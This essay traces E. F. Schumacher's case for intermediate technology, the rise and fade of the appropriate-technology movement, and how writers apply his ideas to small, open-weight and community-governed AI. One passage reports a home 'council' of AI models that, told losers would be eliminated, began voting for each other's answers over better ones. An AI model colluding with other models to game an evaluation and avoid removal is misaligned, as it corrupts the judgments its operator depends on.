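# Schumacher's "Small Is Beautiful", appropriate technology and the case for small, local AI

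## Schumacher's case for intermediate technology, 1955 to 1973

Centralized AI is artificial intelligence that a few companies train, own and run in their data centres and rent to everyone else. Its best-known products are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which are very expensive to train. The developer of an open-weight model releases the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model responds), so other people can download them and run the model on their own machines.

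Some critics of centralized AI cite the economist E. F. Schumacher, who died in 1977. *Small is Beautiful* (Schumacher, 1973) argued that ordinary people should have equipment they can afford, run on a small scale and use with skill, and that very expensive technology concentrates wealth and power. In a newsletter, the Schumacher Center for a New Economics (*Technology with a Human Face*) calls his caution no less relevant to recent advances in AI. His argument fits AI imperfectly, because a rented model can be cheap to use and far too expensive to own. Schumacher was thinking about looms and ploughs, and he mostly assumed that equipment that was cheap to use would also be cheap to own.

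### Burma, India and the coal board

Ernst Friedrich Schumacher was born in Germany in 1911, studied at Oxford and left Nazi Germany for London in 1937. The British interned him briefly in 1940, and he then worked as a farm labourer. From 1950 to 1970 he was an economist at the National Coal Board, the state company that ran Britain's mines. Leonard (2022), in *Between the ‘Hand-Loom’ and the ‘Samson Stripper’*, used family papers and internal company documents to trace how Schumacher came to distrust heavy technology.

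Schumacher's thinking turned in Burma, where he spent the first three months of 1955 as a United Nations consultant in Rangoon, assessing a development plan drawn up by American consultants. They wanted dams, coal mines, roads and industrialised farming, and they wanted the Burmese to work harder and consume more. His official evaluation was restrained, but privately he was horrified. He wrote a paper called "Economics in a Buddhist Country", in which he argued that the plan would damage the culture it was supposed to help. He thought economics was a product of Western materialism, and that a society hoping to satisfy modest wants with modest means needed a different kind. A revised version of the paper became "Buddhist Economics", the best-known chapter of "Small Is Beautiful".

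The paper led to an invitation to a conference at Poona, India, in early 1961. Schumacher told his audience that destitution on the Indian scale was abnormal in human history. He blamed sudden modernisation, because new transport had exposed village producers to cheap goods from distant factories and they had lost their livelihoods. In an essay that July he described bullock carts and jet engines side by side, with planners expecting a whole society to jump from one to the other. He returned in November 1962 for six weeks as an adviser to the Indian Planning Commission, touring workshops and factories. He concluded that protecting cottage industries would not be enough. According to his biographer Barbara Wood, quoted in the STEPS Centre's *Concept of ‘Intermediate Technology’ introduced*, he thought the missing element was a level of technology more productive than village tools but much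 simpler and less capital-intensive than Western imports.

Back in London, Schumacher was helping to mechanise the pits. Alfred Robens, who became chairman of the coal board in 1960, made him director of statistics the next year, and Schumacher later sat on a committee that oversaw closures and layoffs. He argued in public for more machinery, such as the Samson Stripper, which cut coal from the face so that men no longer had to hack it out with picks. Miners acknowledged that the machines removed the hardest labour, but they also told interviewers that they had lost control over their own work and that the noise drowned out the cracking sounds that used to warn them of danger. In a lecture for evening students around 1960, Schumacher said that an economist like himself had to lead a "double life", concerned with productivity at work and uninterested in it at heart. This could be called hypocrisy,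 though Leonard is more sympathetic and points out that Robens let Schumacher travel abroad because he was so useful at home.

### Cost per workplace

Schumacher's argument starts from unemployment. India's Third Five-Year Plan, for 1961 to 1966, was meant to provide work for about 14 million people. The labour force would grow by over 17 million in the same period, and at least 9 million people were already out of work. In his report to the Planning Commission, which appears in Clark, Lall and colleagues' *India at Midpassage* (1964), he complained that nobody had asked how much India could afford to pay for each workplace.

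An artisan might use tools worth seven shillings, while a factory worker operated machines worth £4,000. One job in steel took £11,900 of capital. Over ten years, the second and third plans put £3,000 million into large industry and mining for 1.5 million jobs, or £2,000 each. Schumacher proposed that engineers design equipment to a target of 1,000 rupees per workplace, then about £74, excluding the building. That was close to what a man could earn in a year. Ten billion rupees, roughly £740 million, would equip ten million workplaces at that price, but only 370,000 at £2,000 each. He called the target a starting point. It would take design studies to find out whether it was realistic, and he accepted that the right figure might be 2,000 rupees.

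In the book he used these costs as symbolic labels, calling the traditional equipment of a poor country a "£1-technology" and the equipment of a rich country a "£1,000-technology". He wanted a £100-technology in between, which he named intermediate technology. A fund of £1 million would create 1,000 workplaces at £1,000 each, or 10,000 at £100 each. It would create a million at £1 each, but those workers would stay about as poor as they were, because the traditional tools produce so little.

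Schumacher argued that people in poor countries could not simply save up for the most advanced equipment. He estimated that in rich countries the capital behind one job was about equal to one worker's annual income, so someone who saved a month's earnings every year could own a workplace after twelve years. If the equipment costs ten times a year's income, the same saver needs 120 years. Expensive technology therefore cannot spread through a poor district by imitation. People see it, know they will never have it, and, according to Schumacher, often give up even the work they used to do.

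He went further and claimed that the £1,000-technology destroys traditional jobs faster than it creates modern ones. His evidence for this is thinner. He cited Puerto Rico, where a vigorous factory programme added about 5,000 jobs a year from 1952 to 1962, while the labour force, without emigration, would have grown by some 40,000 a year. These figures show that factories could not absorb the new workers, but not how many traditional jobs the factories destroyed.

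Four conditions for rural employment follow from all this:

1. Workplaces should be where people already live, so that nobody has to move to a big city to find one.
2. They should be cheap enough, on average, to create in large numbers without impossible levels of saving or imports.
3. Production methods should be simple, and so should the organisation, finance and marketing around them.
4. Production should rely mainly on local materials and serve mainly local use.

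Schumacher had visited a textile mill in Africa that broke nearly all of them. The manager was proud that it was as automated as any in the world, and explained that his task was to "eliminate the human factor". He had imported the machines, the senior managers and maintenance staff to run them, and even the raw materials, because local cotton was too short for the quality of yarn he wanted.

### The three tests, and two kinds of loom

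Schumacher meant the four conditions for poor rural districts, but he also set out three requirements for technology everywhere. Methods and equipment should be cheap enough for virtually everyone, suitable for small-scale use, and compatible with the human need for creative work. He wrote that things are bound to go wrong if a society neglects even one of these.

For the first test, Schumacher proposed that the average cost of a workplace should not exceed the yearly earnings of an able industrial worker. A society that goes well above this limit, he argued, can expect concentrated wealth and people it cannot employ. He offered the limit as his own conclusion and did not derive it. He supported the second test partly by arguing that many small operations do less damage than a few huge ones, because each is weak compared with nature's power to recover. This does not always hold, since the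 damage from a million small polluters can add up. He also argued that human knowledge is patchy and depends more on experiment than on understanding, so the greatest danger comes from applying partial knowledge on a vast scale. This is a good argument for trying things on a small scale first.

Schumacher considered creativity perhaps the most important test, and he explained it with a distinction between tools and machines borrowed from the art historian Ananda Coomaraswamy. A carpet loom is a tool. It enlarges the weaver's skill by holding the warp threads taut while the weaver's fingers work the pile around them. A power loom is a machine because "it does the essentially human part of the work", leaving the worker to serve the equipment.

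Coomaraswamy held that the craftsman can always tell a tool from a machine, if allowed to. That test works well for carpets but less clearly for coal, where the "human part" of the work included swinging a pick in a low seam, and where the miners themselves had mixed feelings. Schumacher's philosophy of work also had a large gap. He believed that work forms character and that unemployment deprives a man of much more than income, yet he wrote in the same chapter that women, on the whole, do not need jobs outside the home.

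### Kaldor's objection

In 1964 Schumacher presented the idea of intermediate technology at a development conference in Cambridge. Nicholas Kaldor, an economist who had worked with him on William Beveridge's wartime plan for full employment, led the criticism. Kaldor said that simple equipment wastes scarce capital and makes goods that cannot compete. *Small Is Beautiful* quotes a version of this argument, which Carson, in *E. F. Schumacher vs. Liberal Technocrats on Third World Development*, traces to a Cambridge volume of 1965. In that version, Kaldor claims that a tenfold increase in capital per worker may bring a twentyfold increase in output per worker. He concludes that a poor country should employ the few people it can equip in the most productive way, because that also gives the fastest growth.

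If a country has a sum K to invest, each workplace costs k, and each worker produces q a year, the money creates K/k jobs and an annual output of K × q/k. Concentrating capital on fewer workers therefore raises total output only if q grows by a larger factor than k. In Kaldor's case, q grows by a factor of twenty and k by a factor of ten, so total output rises.

Suppose a worker with £100 of equipment produces £50 a year. A worker with £1,000 of equipment would produce £1,000 a year by Kaldor's ratio. The invented figures below show what £1 million buys, with a third row for a modern factory running at 40% of capacity.

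| Equipment | Jobs | Output per worker | Total output | Output per £1 of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 per workplace | 10,000 | £50 | £500,000 | £0.50 |
| £1,000 per workplace, full capacity | 1,000 | £1,000 | £1,000,000 | £1.00 |
| £1,000 per workplace, 40% capacity | 1,000 | £400 | £400,000 | £0.40 |

At full capacity Kaldor wins on output, two to one, though he employs a tenth as many people. The third row is Schumacher's first reply. Advanced machinery in a rural district often stands idle for want of raw materials, transport, finance or organisation, and in this example the advantage is gone once the factory runs below half its capacity. Output per unit of capital is therefore not a fixed property of the machine. (Schumacher calls this quantity the capital/output ratio, a phrase that economists normally use for its inverse.)

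He also denied that there was any law behind the twentyfold figure. Firms mechanise to get more output from each worker, and output per pound of capital can rise or fall as a result. One of his examples supports him. A newly designed small ammonia plant cost about $30,000 per ton of capacity, against about $50,000 for a larger plant of conventional design. But the small plant relied on clever modern engineering, so the example doesn't show whether hand tools use capital well.

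Schumacher's main reply was that Kaldor treated capital as a fixed quantity. If there is earth to move, some of the unemployed can make wheelbarrows while others make the goods the workers will want to buy. In the example above, the 10,000 workers would match Kaldor's output if they built another £1 million of simple equipment and another 10,000 people came to use it. That is £100 of equipment each, or two years' output. Building it is possible but slow, and everyone needs food in the meantime. Kaldor held that employment is also limited by the supply of food and other goods that wages buy. Schumacher answered that the unemployed already consume something, however little, while producing nothing.

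Schumacher overstated his case on competitiveness. He wrote that design studies had "universally demonstrated" that well-chosen intermediate products could be cheaper than those of modern city factories, but he gave no figures. He made a more defensible claim in an article for the *Observer* newspaper. By Leonard's account, he said there that only design studies and practical investigation could settle which technology used capital best and whether its goods could compete. That seems right, and it means that neither man could settle the dispute by argument alone. They also had different goals. Schumacher thought it more important for everybody to produce something than for a few people to produce a great deal, even if total output was sometimes lower at first.

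Many of the Indian and African delegates at Cambridge opposed Schumacher and asked for the most advanced technology available. Schumacher answered the charge that he was withholding the best technology by saying that it came from people who were not in need. Officials at a conference are indeed not destitute villagers, but he did not speak for the villagers either.

### How small?

Schumacher wrote that every activity has its own appropriate scale and that there is no single answer to the question of size. He stressed smallness because he saw an "almost universal idolatry of gigantism", and said that if people had worshipped smallness instead, one would have to push the other way. He expected the modern sector of poor countries to continue, and he accepted that some products can only come from sophisticated industry. He also did not think small size was enough to make a technology suitable.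 A small firm whose workplaces cost £2,000 each was as wrong for a poor district as a large one. The book's title has misled people about its content, which is partly understandable because he also wrote that to go for gigantism is to go for self-destruction.

Schumacher thought that large organisations were here to stay and that the task was to achieve smallness inside them. The coal board had tried to do this by giving its divisions some of the independence of separate firms. His guiding rule was subsidiarity, the idea from Catholic social teaching that a larger body should not take over what a smaller one can do. In his view, anyone who wants to centralise has to show both that the lower level cannot do the job satisfactorily and that the higher level can do it much better. He thought the centre would gain authority from this restraint, since people give their loyalty to small units first.

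Schumacher discusses computers in a chapter called "A Machine to Foretell the Future?" He accepts their use for mathematics and for scheduling production, but argues that economic forecasting depends on human judgment. He also argues that a pattern too faint to find without a computer is too weak to project into the future.

### ITDG and its catalogue

Schumacher and a few associates set up the Intermediate Technology Development Group (ITDG) in London to put the idea into practice. ITDG is now the charity Practical Action, whose timeline dates the founding to 1965. Practical Action's *E F Schumacher's founding philosophy and how it still guides us today* and Varma's *E. F. Schumacher* both give 1966. Both dates are probably right. Leonard describes about twenty volunteers coming together one May, a few months before the *Observer* article, which the STEPS Centre dates to August 1965. The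 group became a company on 21 February 1966, according to the official British register (Companies House, *Company Overview for PRACTICAL ACTION (00871954)*).

ITDG had no money to pay Schumacher, so he stayed at the coal board. ITDG's first big product, in 1967, was a catalogue called *Tools for Progress*, which took a year to research, with funds from Oxfam and other donors. It listed rice hullers, a hand-powered loom for mats, a machine for shelling peanuts, and an animal-drawn bar that could serve as plough, harrow or hoe. It named a British supplier next to each illustrated item. Schumacher had complained that exporters' catalogues were still the main source of technical assistance for poor countries. *Tools for Progress* was also an exporters' catalogue, though its goods were much cheaper and simpler.

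The catalogue was not very green, since it offered artificial fertilisers from Imperial Chemical Industries and carried a full page for Shell's insecticides and herbicides. It also included crop sprayers, and greenhouse smoke bombs that contained lindane, dieldrin or DDT. Schumacher was a member of the Soil Association, which promoted organic farming, and he had read *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 attack on pesticides. Leonard treats the chemicals as pragmatic concessions in a catalogue that was otherwise traditional in spirit. Still, a fertiliser that a farmer has to buy every season from a British chemical company is hard to reconcile with the idea of local materials for local use.

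ITDG received inquiries from several countries, and from 1968 it organised panels of volunteer experts to answer them. Schumacher left the coal board in 1970. Three years later he combined his essays for the magazine *Resurgence* with other papers on development, and persuaded a small publisher, Anthony Blond, to take the manuscript, which became *Small is Beautiful*. Ralph Harris of the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs mocked the book's "engaging other-worldliness" in the *Spectator*, while Peter Barnes, in the *New Republic*, thought Schumacher deserved the Nobel Prize in economics. The book sold especially well in North America, and Schumacher spent the last four years of his life giving talks about it.

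## What the movement achieved and why it faded, 1973 to 2010

In 1977, the last year of his life, Schumacher toured the United States for six weeks. Governors and senators introduced him to standing-room-only audiences, and he finished with a visit to President Jimmy Carter. In *An Introduction to AT*, Greene (1978) thought the energy message that Carter sent to Congress a few weeks later echoed the movement's thinking.

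By then most supporters spoke of appropriate technology, meaning small, affordable, locally maintained tools suited to the people who use them. ITDG had dropped the word "intermediate" at a conference in 1968, partly because it sounded inferior. The new name was vaguer, but institutions liked it. Governor Jerry Brown of California opened an Office of Appropriate Technology in 1976. The federal government funded two organisations. The National Center for Appropriate Technology in Butte, Montana, looked for ways to save energy in poor communities, and Appropriate Technology International worked abroad. The OECD listed 680 organisations in the field in 1977. *Appropriate Measures*, an essay in Real Life magazine, puts the number above 1,000 by the early 1980s.

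These counts of offices and groups don't measure how many people used the tools. Greene's informal survey suggested that nine in ten Americans had never heard of appropriate technology. But the electricity companies' trade association filled an entire issue of its magazine with attacks on it.

### Two branches

According to Peterson's *Appropriate Technology* (2008), the movement grew out of two complaints. In poor countries, people complained that imported factories needed capital, skills and infrastructure that the country lacked, and left its many workers idle. In rich countries, they complained that large-scale technology used up natural resources, concentrated power and took the skill out of work. The 1973 oil crisis made the second complaint urgent, and most of the people behind it came from the environmental movement.

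Their projects included windmills, organic farms, solar heating and pedal-powered garden tools. The New Alchemy Institute on Cape Cod designed "arks", buildings meant to supply a family's food, energy and shelter for no more than the price of a new house. Amory Lovins, the best-known advocate of small-scale renewable energy, hoped that political and economic power would disperse if communities could produce their own energy. According to Pursell's *The Machine in America* (2007), the state of California put up solar-heated offices, ran a fleet of vehicles on a mixture of petrol and alcohol, and became the country's largest producer of electricity from wind.

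Farmers in Malawi and solar enthusiasts in Massachusetts both disliked unsuitable machinery but had little else in common. The farmers needed higher incomes, while the enthusiasts usually had them already and wanted to depend less on large companies. A tool could therefore succeed in one branch of the movement and be useless in the other.

The aid branch relied heavily on volunteers. *Technology* (McRobie, 1976), a paper by ITDG's director, describes panels with some 230 experts on subjects from boats to rural health. Schumacher's *Intermediate Technology* (1975) also describes their work, including a tool for bending metal to fit the wheel of an ox-cart. The cheapest modern equipment ITDG could find cost £700 and needed electricity. Engineers at an English agricultural college improved an old hand tool from a French village. Their version cost £7, and a village blacksmith could make it.

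He also described farmers in Malawi who doubled their yields with the help of an aid mission and went back to their old methods a year later. The mission's farming advice was good, but the farmers had no transport. The women had been carrying the surplus to market on their heads, for miles, and refused to do it again. ITDG brought in a simple ox-cart design, had a scrap dealer make the metal parts from wrecked cars, and trained local carpenters to build the rest.

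### The egg-tray machine

Schumacher's favourite example came from Zambia, where egg producers had run out of packaging. Nearly all the world's egg trays came from one multinational based in Copenhagen. It offered to build a factory in Lusaka, until ITDG explained that Zambia needed only about a million trays a year. The company's smallest machine cost £250,000 and made a million trays a month, and its engineers thought a smaller one would be uneconomic.

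ITDG gave the problem to a young designer. Working at an art college in London, he redesigned the tray within six weeks so that people could stack and ship it without wooden crates. He then developed a small machine to make the trays. The prototype was built at the University of Reading, and a Scottish manufacturer put the machine on sale. It had 2% of the capacity of the smallest existing machine and cost 2% as much. That implies a price of about £5,000 and an output of 240,000 trays a year, so Zambia would need five machines.

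| Equipment | Cost | Trays made per year | Capital per yearly tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large machine, fully used | £250,000 | 12 million | 2.1p |
| One large machine, supplying only Zambia | £250,000 | 1 million | 25p |
| Five small machines, supplying only Zambia | £25,000 | 1 million | 2.5p |

The small machine uses capital about as well as the large one when both run at full capacity. In Zambia, where the large machine would stand idle eleven months out of twelve, the small ones use it ten times better. This is good evidence for Schumacher's reply to Kaldor that expensive equipment loses its advantage when it stands idle. That reply has limits, though, because a country that needed twelve million trays would save no capital by using the small machines.

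The calculation leaves out wages, waste paper and power, for which Schumacher gave no figures. He reported "lusty" sales and installations in several African countries, also without numbers. Zambians still had to import the machine, but they could now buy one that fitted their market.

### A pump that sold, and a tool carrier that didn't

The treadle pump reached far more people. A farmer walks in place on two pedals to draw up shallow groundwater and irrigate a small field. Polak (2010), in *The Death of Appropriate Technology I*, gives a price of $25, including the installed well, and sales of more than 2.5 million. At that price, farmers would have spent over $60 million. Polak founded International Development Enterprises (IDE), the organisation that sold the pump, so the sales figure is not independent. It also doesn't measure how much the pump added to farmers' incomes.

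Peterson notes that hand and treadle pumps work where groundwater lies within about ten metres of the surface, while deeper wells need electric pumps. She compares several ways of supplying water, including a playground roundabout that pumps water while children ride on it. More than a thousand of these roundabouts were in use in southern Africa by 2008. Each cost several thousand dollars, which was more than most villages could afford. A charity raised the money, so the villages did not have to decide whether the pumps were worth the price.

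Polak's example of failure is the African tool carrier, a frame to which a farmer could bolt a plough, a cultivator or a cart. He recalls asking a young engineer who was designing one around 1990 what it would cost, and the engineer had no idea. By Polak's account, the project wasted millions of dollars because the carrier was far too expensive for small farmers and donors had to subsidise its distribution. He doesn't give its price or say how many farmers tried it.

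### Did the tinkerers kill it?

Polak concluded that the movement died because its leaders were "well-intentioned tinkerers instead of hard-nosed entrepreneurs". As far as he knew, only a handful of its tools had reached more than 10,000 people. He wanted designers to start with a price customers would pay and work backwards.

Polak's criticism of the tool carrier is strong, and the pump shows that his method can work, though he was praising his own organisation's approach. His criticism is also less fair to ITDG than to the movement as a whole. Schumacher had started from a target cost per workplace, and he wanted business people on every ITDG panel because he thought civil servants could not make a project viable. The egg-tray machine also began with a customer and the size of a market.

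Some useful things are also hard to sell to individual farmers. ITDG trained building contractors in Nigeria, demonstrated rainwater tanks in Botswana, and let other countries copy the methods. McRobie argued that no major commercial or political interest stood to gain from publicising cheaper, labour-using methods. If so, markets alone would produce too little of this knowledge, and somebody else would have to pay for it.

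Polak thinks donors stopped funding the movement because they saw so few results. He mentions the closure of GATE in Germany and TOOL in the Netherlands, and Appropriate Technology International's loss of congressional funding. His explanation is plausible for the aid branch, which he says had died about ten years before he wrote. It is a poor explanation for the movement's decline in the United States in the early 1980s, when the public offices lost their political protectors before most of their ideas had been tried on any scale.

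### Oil, Reagan and the nuclear budget

Expensive oil had helped the movement grow in rich countries. Oil prices fell in the early 1980s and collapsed in 1986, which removed much of the financial reason for saving energy. Politics had already shifted towards markets and private enterprise under Margaret Thatcher, who came to power in Britain in 1979, and Ronald Reagan, who took office in the United States in 1981. By the end of 1981, the agency that funded the centre in Montana no longer existed. In California, Brown's Republican successor, George Deukmejian, abolished the state's Office of Appropriate Technology.

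Real Life also suggests that Schumacher's death fragmented the movement. It may have, but the number of organisations kept rising for several years afterwards.

Pursell puts more weight on the interests behind large technology. In 1974 Congress gave $77 million to solar power and $60 million to solar heating and cooling of buildings. Nuclear energy got $2.2 billion, sixteen times as much as the two solar programmes together. Even the solar money tended to go to giant projects. Boeing proposed an orbiting mirror of perhaps 25 square miles to reflect sunlight to a power station on the ground. The existing electricity companies would have sold the power. By 1990 the Department of Energy was spending $12.2 billion a year, of which $35.5 million went to research on solar cells.

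Judging by these figures, small technology did not compete on equal terms in the 1970s. But the figures explain why the alternatives stayed small better than why support for them collapsed, because nuclear power was also subsidized while the movement was growing. Pursell adds a cultural explanation, that Americans wanted to feel strong again after losing in Vietnam and had no patience with anything small and soft. This may be true, but it is difficult to test.

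In South America the political obstacles were harsher. *Technology For Autonomy And Resistance*, a study of the movement there, lists political repression, scarce funding, indifferent scientific institutions and fading interest abroad.

### Second-rate tools and missing politics

Many of the intended users were suspicious from the start. Schumacher recalled that people in Delhi called him an imperialist, a fascist and a racist after he first recommended intermediate technology to India. Greene reports that critics in the 1970s still accused rich countries of handing out second-rate technology and keeping the best for themselves. A Soviet paper at an international conference described the idea as a Western trick.

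McRobie replied that designing good, cheap equipment for local conditions takes the best scientific knowledge. The metal-bending tool supports his claim, but good design did not settle who should choose the tool. The American enthusiasts also partly answered the criticism, because they had chosen windmills and solar heaters for themselves. But most of them, unlike villagers, could go back to the electricity grid if the windmill broke.

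Critics on the left thought the movement had mistaken political problems for technical ones. Dickson (1981), in *The Politics of Alternative Technology*, argued that poor countries received unsuitable machinery because multinational companies and banks controlled investment, and that better designs would leave that control in place. He pointed out that companies were already adapting, with Grumman, an American aircraft maker, producing solar heaters for India. Ricardo Navarro, who ran an appropriate-technology centre in El Salvador, wrote in a note printed with Dickson's article that the poor also needed an "appropriate economic system". He still favoured pilot projects, as long as nobody expected them to cure poverty on their own.

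The best evidence for this view is a case from India described in Willoughby's *Technology Choice* (1990). A biogas digester turns cattle dung into gas for cooking. A. K. N. Reddy and his colleagues in Bangalore found that small digesters widened the gap between landowners and poor peasants where a few landowners held most of the land. Larger digesters owned by groups of peasants would have done more for the poor. Unequal ownership therefore made the smaller digester the worse choice in these villages.

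In *A Review of Plausible Criticisms* (1990), a chapter of the same book, Willoughby defends the movement by arguing that choosing a technology is a form of politics, and that social change usually fails unless the technology changes too. Schumacher had gone further, telling an audience that politicians come and go but "as long as the technology doesn't change, they can't do anything". The biogas case fits Willoughby's position better than Schumacher's, because the villagers needed a different machine and also needed to own it together.

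### Radical monopoly

The priest and social critic Ivan Illich published *Tools for Conviviality* in the same year as "Small Is Beautiful". He was less interested in inventing alternatives than in limiting what already existed. He used the term radical monopoly for a technology so dominant that people can hardly live without it. Where everyone needs a car, for example, cars have a radical monopoly even if no single company has an ordinary monopoly on selling them.

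As more people drive, governments build motorways, and shops and jobs move to places that are easy to reach by car. Walking and cycling become slower and more dangerous, even for people who never wanted to drive. A better bicycle won't help them much, because the problem is the roads and the distances. Illich concluded that limits on a dominant technology can make people freer.

A serious objection to the whole movement is that an alternative will stay marginal unless somebody also restrains the technology it is meant to replace. The treadle pump is a partial counterexample, because it sold in the millions without any restriction on motor pumps. But it went mostly to farmers whom motorised irrigation had not reached, so it displaced very little. The objection is much stronger where the dominant technology has already reshaped everyone's surroundings, as cars and the electricity grid have.

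American energy law offered a middle way. Congress didn't cap the size of power stations, but it required electricity companies to buy power from any producer, at prices that reflected the cost of building new plants. This gave small producers access to the network on terms that could make a windmill profitable, which no improvement to the windmill itself could have done. California's government was also promoting wind power at the time, so the law doesn't fully explain the state's success.

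### The personal computer

The personal computer seemed to be the movement's great success. Stewart Brand's *Whole Earth Catalog*, launched in 1968 for readers who wanted to live independently, had taught a generation to see tools as a means of personal freedom. A computer that fit on a desk suited that outlook because one person could own it and program it without asking a company or a university for time on a large machine. By Schumacher's three tests (cheap enough for almost everyone, suited to small-scale use, compatible with creative work), it did badly only on price, and the price kept falling.

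Later events fit this view poorly. Offices bought millions of personal computers, and large firms used them to do more of what they already did. Most owners came to depend on one company, Microsoft, for their operating system. Once the machines were connected to the internet, people also used them to reach services that ran on other companies' computers. The historian Andrew Kirk, quoted in Real Life, writes that small-scale inventions like the personal computer could "even strengthen the very systems they were designed to subvert".

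Even if Kirk is right, the hobbyists got a powerful tool of their own, and many did creative work with it. But owning a computer gave them little say over the software and networks that made it useful. For those who hope open-weight models will loosen the hold of centralized AI, the personal computer is a closer precedent than the treadle pump, which works without further help from its maker once installed.

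### What survived

ITDG outlived most of the organisations it had inspired. It took the name Practical Action in 2005 and continued to work on energy, farming and water in Latin America, Africa and South Asia. Polak, who was mostly critical of the movement's organisations, thought Practical Action was still doing well in 2010, with the help of donors who admired Schumacher's book. The centre in Montana survived by taking contracts from other government departments, and now trains small farmers and advises on energy use in buildings.

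Universities continued some of the aid branch's work. Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began teaching students to design very cheap products for poor customers, with the attention to price that Polak had demanded.

Wind power also survived, but it did not stay small. In the 1990s a Californian company with origins partly in Jerry Brown's years as governor won the right to build a wind farm on royal land in Wales.

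## How writers apply Schumacher's argument to AI

Writers on AI reach Schumacher's conclusions more often than they mention him. Several proposals for small or community-controlled AI do not mention him, and some of the writers who cite him say little about AI.

### Who cites Schumacher, and who doesn't

In October 2025, Richard Murphy, a British accounting professor and campaigner, wrote a post on his blog, Tax Research UK, about what he called the Schumacher Question of why people go on worshipping size, speed and growth when these destroy the foundations of well-being. He wanted local production, cooperatives and an economy that stays within natural limits. He mentioned AI only in passing, when he called Schumacher's warning about technology prophetic, and did not propose smaller models. He produced the series that includes the post using what he called "directed AI searches", then edited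 the results. The post credits Schumacher with a remark about economists measuring "the cost of everything and the value of nothing", which is very close to Oscar Wilde's definition of a cynic. Murphy's *Should we live in fear of AI* (2026), also on Tax Research UK, does not mention Schumacher. In it, he welcomed the chance to free people from drudgery but worried about who controls the industry.

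The Schumacher Center has republished a lecture on limits and self-restraint. In *Reflection on Human Scale*, Medish (2023) listed overdependence on computer networks and AI as one of four threats to human survival, along with climate change, pandemics and weapons of mass destruction. He offered no design for a better kind of AI. The academic article *Schumacher In The Age Of Generative AI* (Berry and Stockman, 2024) applies Schumacher's social theory of technology to systems that produce text and images.

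Rainer Rehak, a researcher at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, made a more definite proposal in *On the (im)possibility of sustainable artificial intelligence* (2024), where he used "small is beautiful" as a rule for choosing models. He wrote that "small AI is beautiful AI" but did not mention Schumacher. He did name Schumacher in a conference talk in October 2026. In the talk's abstract, *Small AI* (FIfFKon, 2026), he extended the idea of smallness from model size to politics, knowledge and culture.

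Some writers reach similar conclusions without drawing on Schumacher. Kostakis and Tympas (2025), technology scholars in Estonia and Greece, want communities to maintain and govern AI together, as they propose in *AI as commons*. The American technologist Anil Dash hopes for "a lot of different little AIs from little responsible players". In *Maybe it's time for lots of little indie AIs to take over*, Dash (2026) suspects that many such tools already exist, though he doesn't list any, and that few people have heard of them because nobody spends billions on promoting them.

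*Three principles for growing an AI ecosystem that works for people* (Taylor, Kehler and colleagues, 2025), published by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, makes a more cautious version of the argument. It proposes local language models, or "LocalMs", which communities would train on their own data and which would complement large models rather than replace them. A consortium of national AI laboratories, patterned on the aircraft maker Airbus, would supply the expensive infrastructure. The article presents as good examples projects led or co-founded by two of its four authors, who disclose the connection.

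In Resurgence, the magazine that published many of Schumacher's essays, Helena Norberg-Hodge, a campaigner for local economies, agrees that tools for such economies would be smaller and slower. But she doubts that AI could be one of them once people account for its social and ecological harm. A reader of Schumacher could reasonably want either small AI or no AI.

### Control

A customer who rents a model can suddenly lose access to it. Dash wrote his essay after officials in the Trump administration had suspended access to Anthropic's newest product. An open-weight model stays on its owner's disk whatever happens to the company that made it. Murphy reports the economist Paul Krugman's worry that the AI boom may leave nothing of lasting value, whereas the railway and dot-com booms left tracks and fibre-optic cable. Open-weight models partly answer that worry because copies would survive a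 crash, although no one would be obliged to update them.

Kostakis and Tympas also want people to be able to inspect the systems they depend on. Their main example is an experiment by the YouTuber PewDiePie, who ran a "council" of AI models at home that answered questions and then voted for the best answer. He told the models he would eliminate any that consistently failed to win votes. They began voting for each other's answers even when better ones were available. He replaced them with simpler models, and the strategic voting stopped.

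Kostakis and Tympas think PewDiePie could diagnose and fix the problem because he controlled the whole system. This is partly right, since he had set the voting rule himself and could see what the models did with it. But a customer of a rented service can also swap one model for another, and neither swapping models nor having a file of several billion numbers explains why a model behaves as it does. The experiment also shows only that people can run models at home. Training one is far more expensive, and somebody else had decided what PewDiePie's models would learn before he had any control over them.

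Kostakis and Tympas admit that the history of free software is a problem for the control argument. In the 1990s, volunteers wrote programs that anyone could use and change, hoping to give everyone a more equal chance. Their operating system, GNU/Linux, spread almost everywhere, and the largest technology companies built their businesses on it. Many of the volunteers made no money from it directly.

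*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom to distinguish an open-access resource, which anyone can take, from a commons, whose members make the rules, contribute to the upkeep and penalise people who break the rules. By this definition, an open-weight model from a company is closer to open access than to a commons. Anyone can copy it, including the company's richest competitors, but the users have no vote on the next version. Copying a model doesn't use it up the way grazing uses up a pasture, but somebody still has to host, document and update it.

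Kostakis and Tympas therefore want not only open code but also public money that goes directly to communities, legal recognition of community ownership, and purchasing rules that favour projects whose users actually govern them. Such rules would also help against "openwashing", passing off a closed system as an open one, which Garrido-Merchán counts among the main threats to an AI commons. Kostakis and Tympas pay more attention to power than Schumacher did. Ford and Harris (2024), in *Reflections on Ecological Social Theory*, criticise him for avoiding any serious analysis of power relations connected to class, race and gender.

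These measures could stop companies from taking over a community's project, but it is less clear that they would weaken the companies. GNU/Linux is still free for anyone to run, yet a few firms dominate the business built on it.

### Resources

Rehak's argument is mainly ecological. Large models need electricity, water, cobalt and lithium, and much of the damage from mining and waste falls on poor countries, while the benefits go mostly to rich ones. He proposes that people stop using AI to gather more evidence about problems they already understand well enough to act on. When they need a computer's help, he recommends a small system built for the job, or ordinary statistics if that is enough.

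He claims that tiny models and advanced statistics cover almost all actual uses of AI. His examples are much narrower, such as saving water and recognising bicycles in images. They are little evidence that these methods can handle writing, translating or programming, which are among the main reasons people use large models.

A better objection is that people can use AI more when each use becomes cheaper, which economists call a rebound effect. A model that needs a tenth of the energy per answer saves energy only while people request fewer than ten times as many answers. If they request twelve times as many, energy consumption rises by 20%. Rehak raises this problem himself and expects rebound effects to cancel most efficiency gains.

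He replies by calling for "digital degrowth", which means using less digital technology overall. That answers the objection, but it makes the size of the model less important, because a society willing to limit its total use of AI could limit its use of large models too. Without such a limit, using small models might not save anything.

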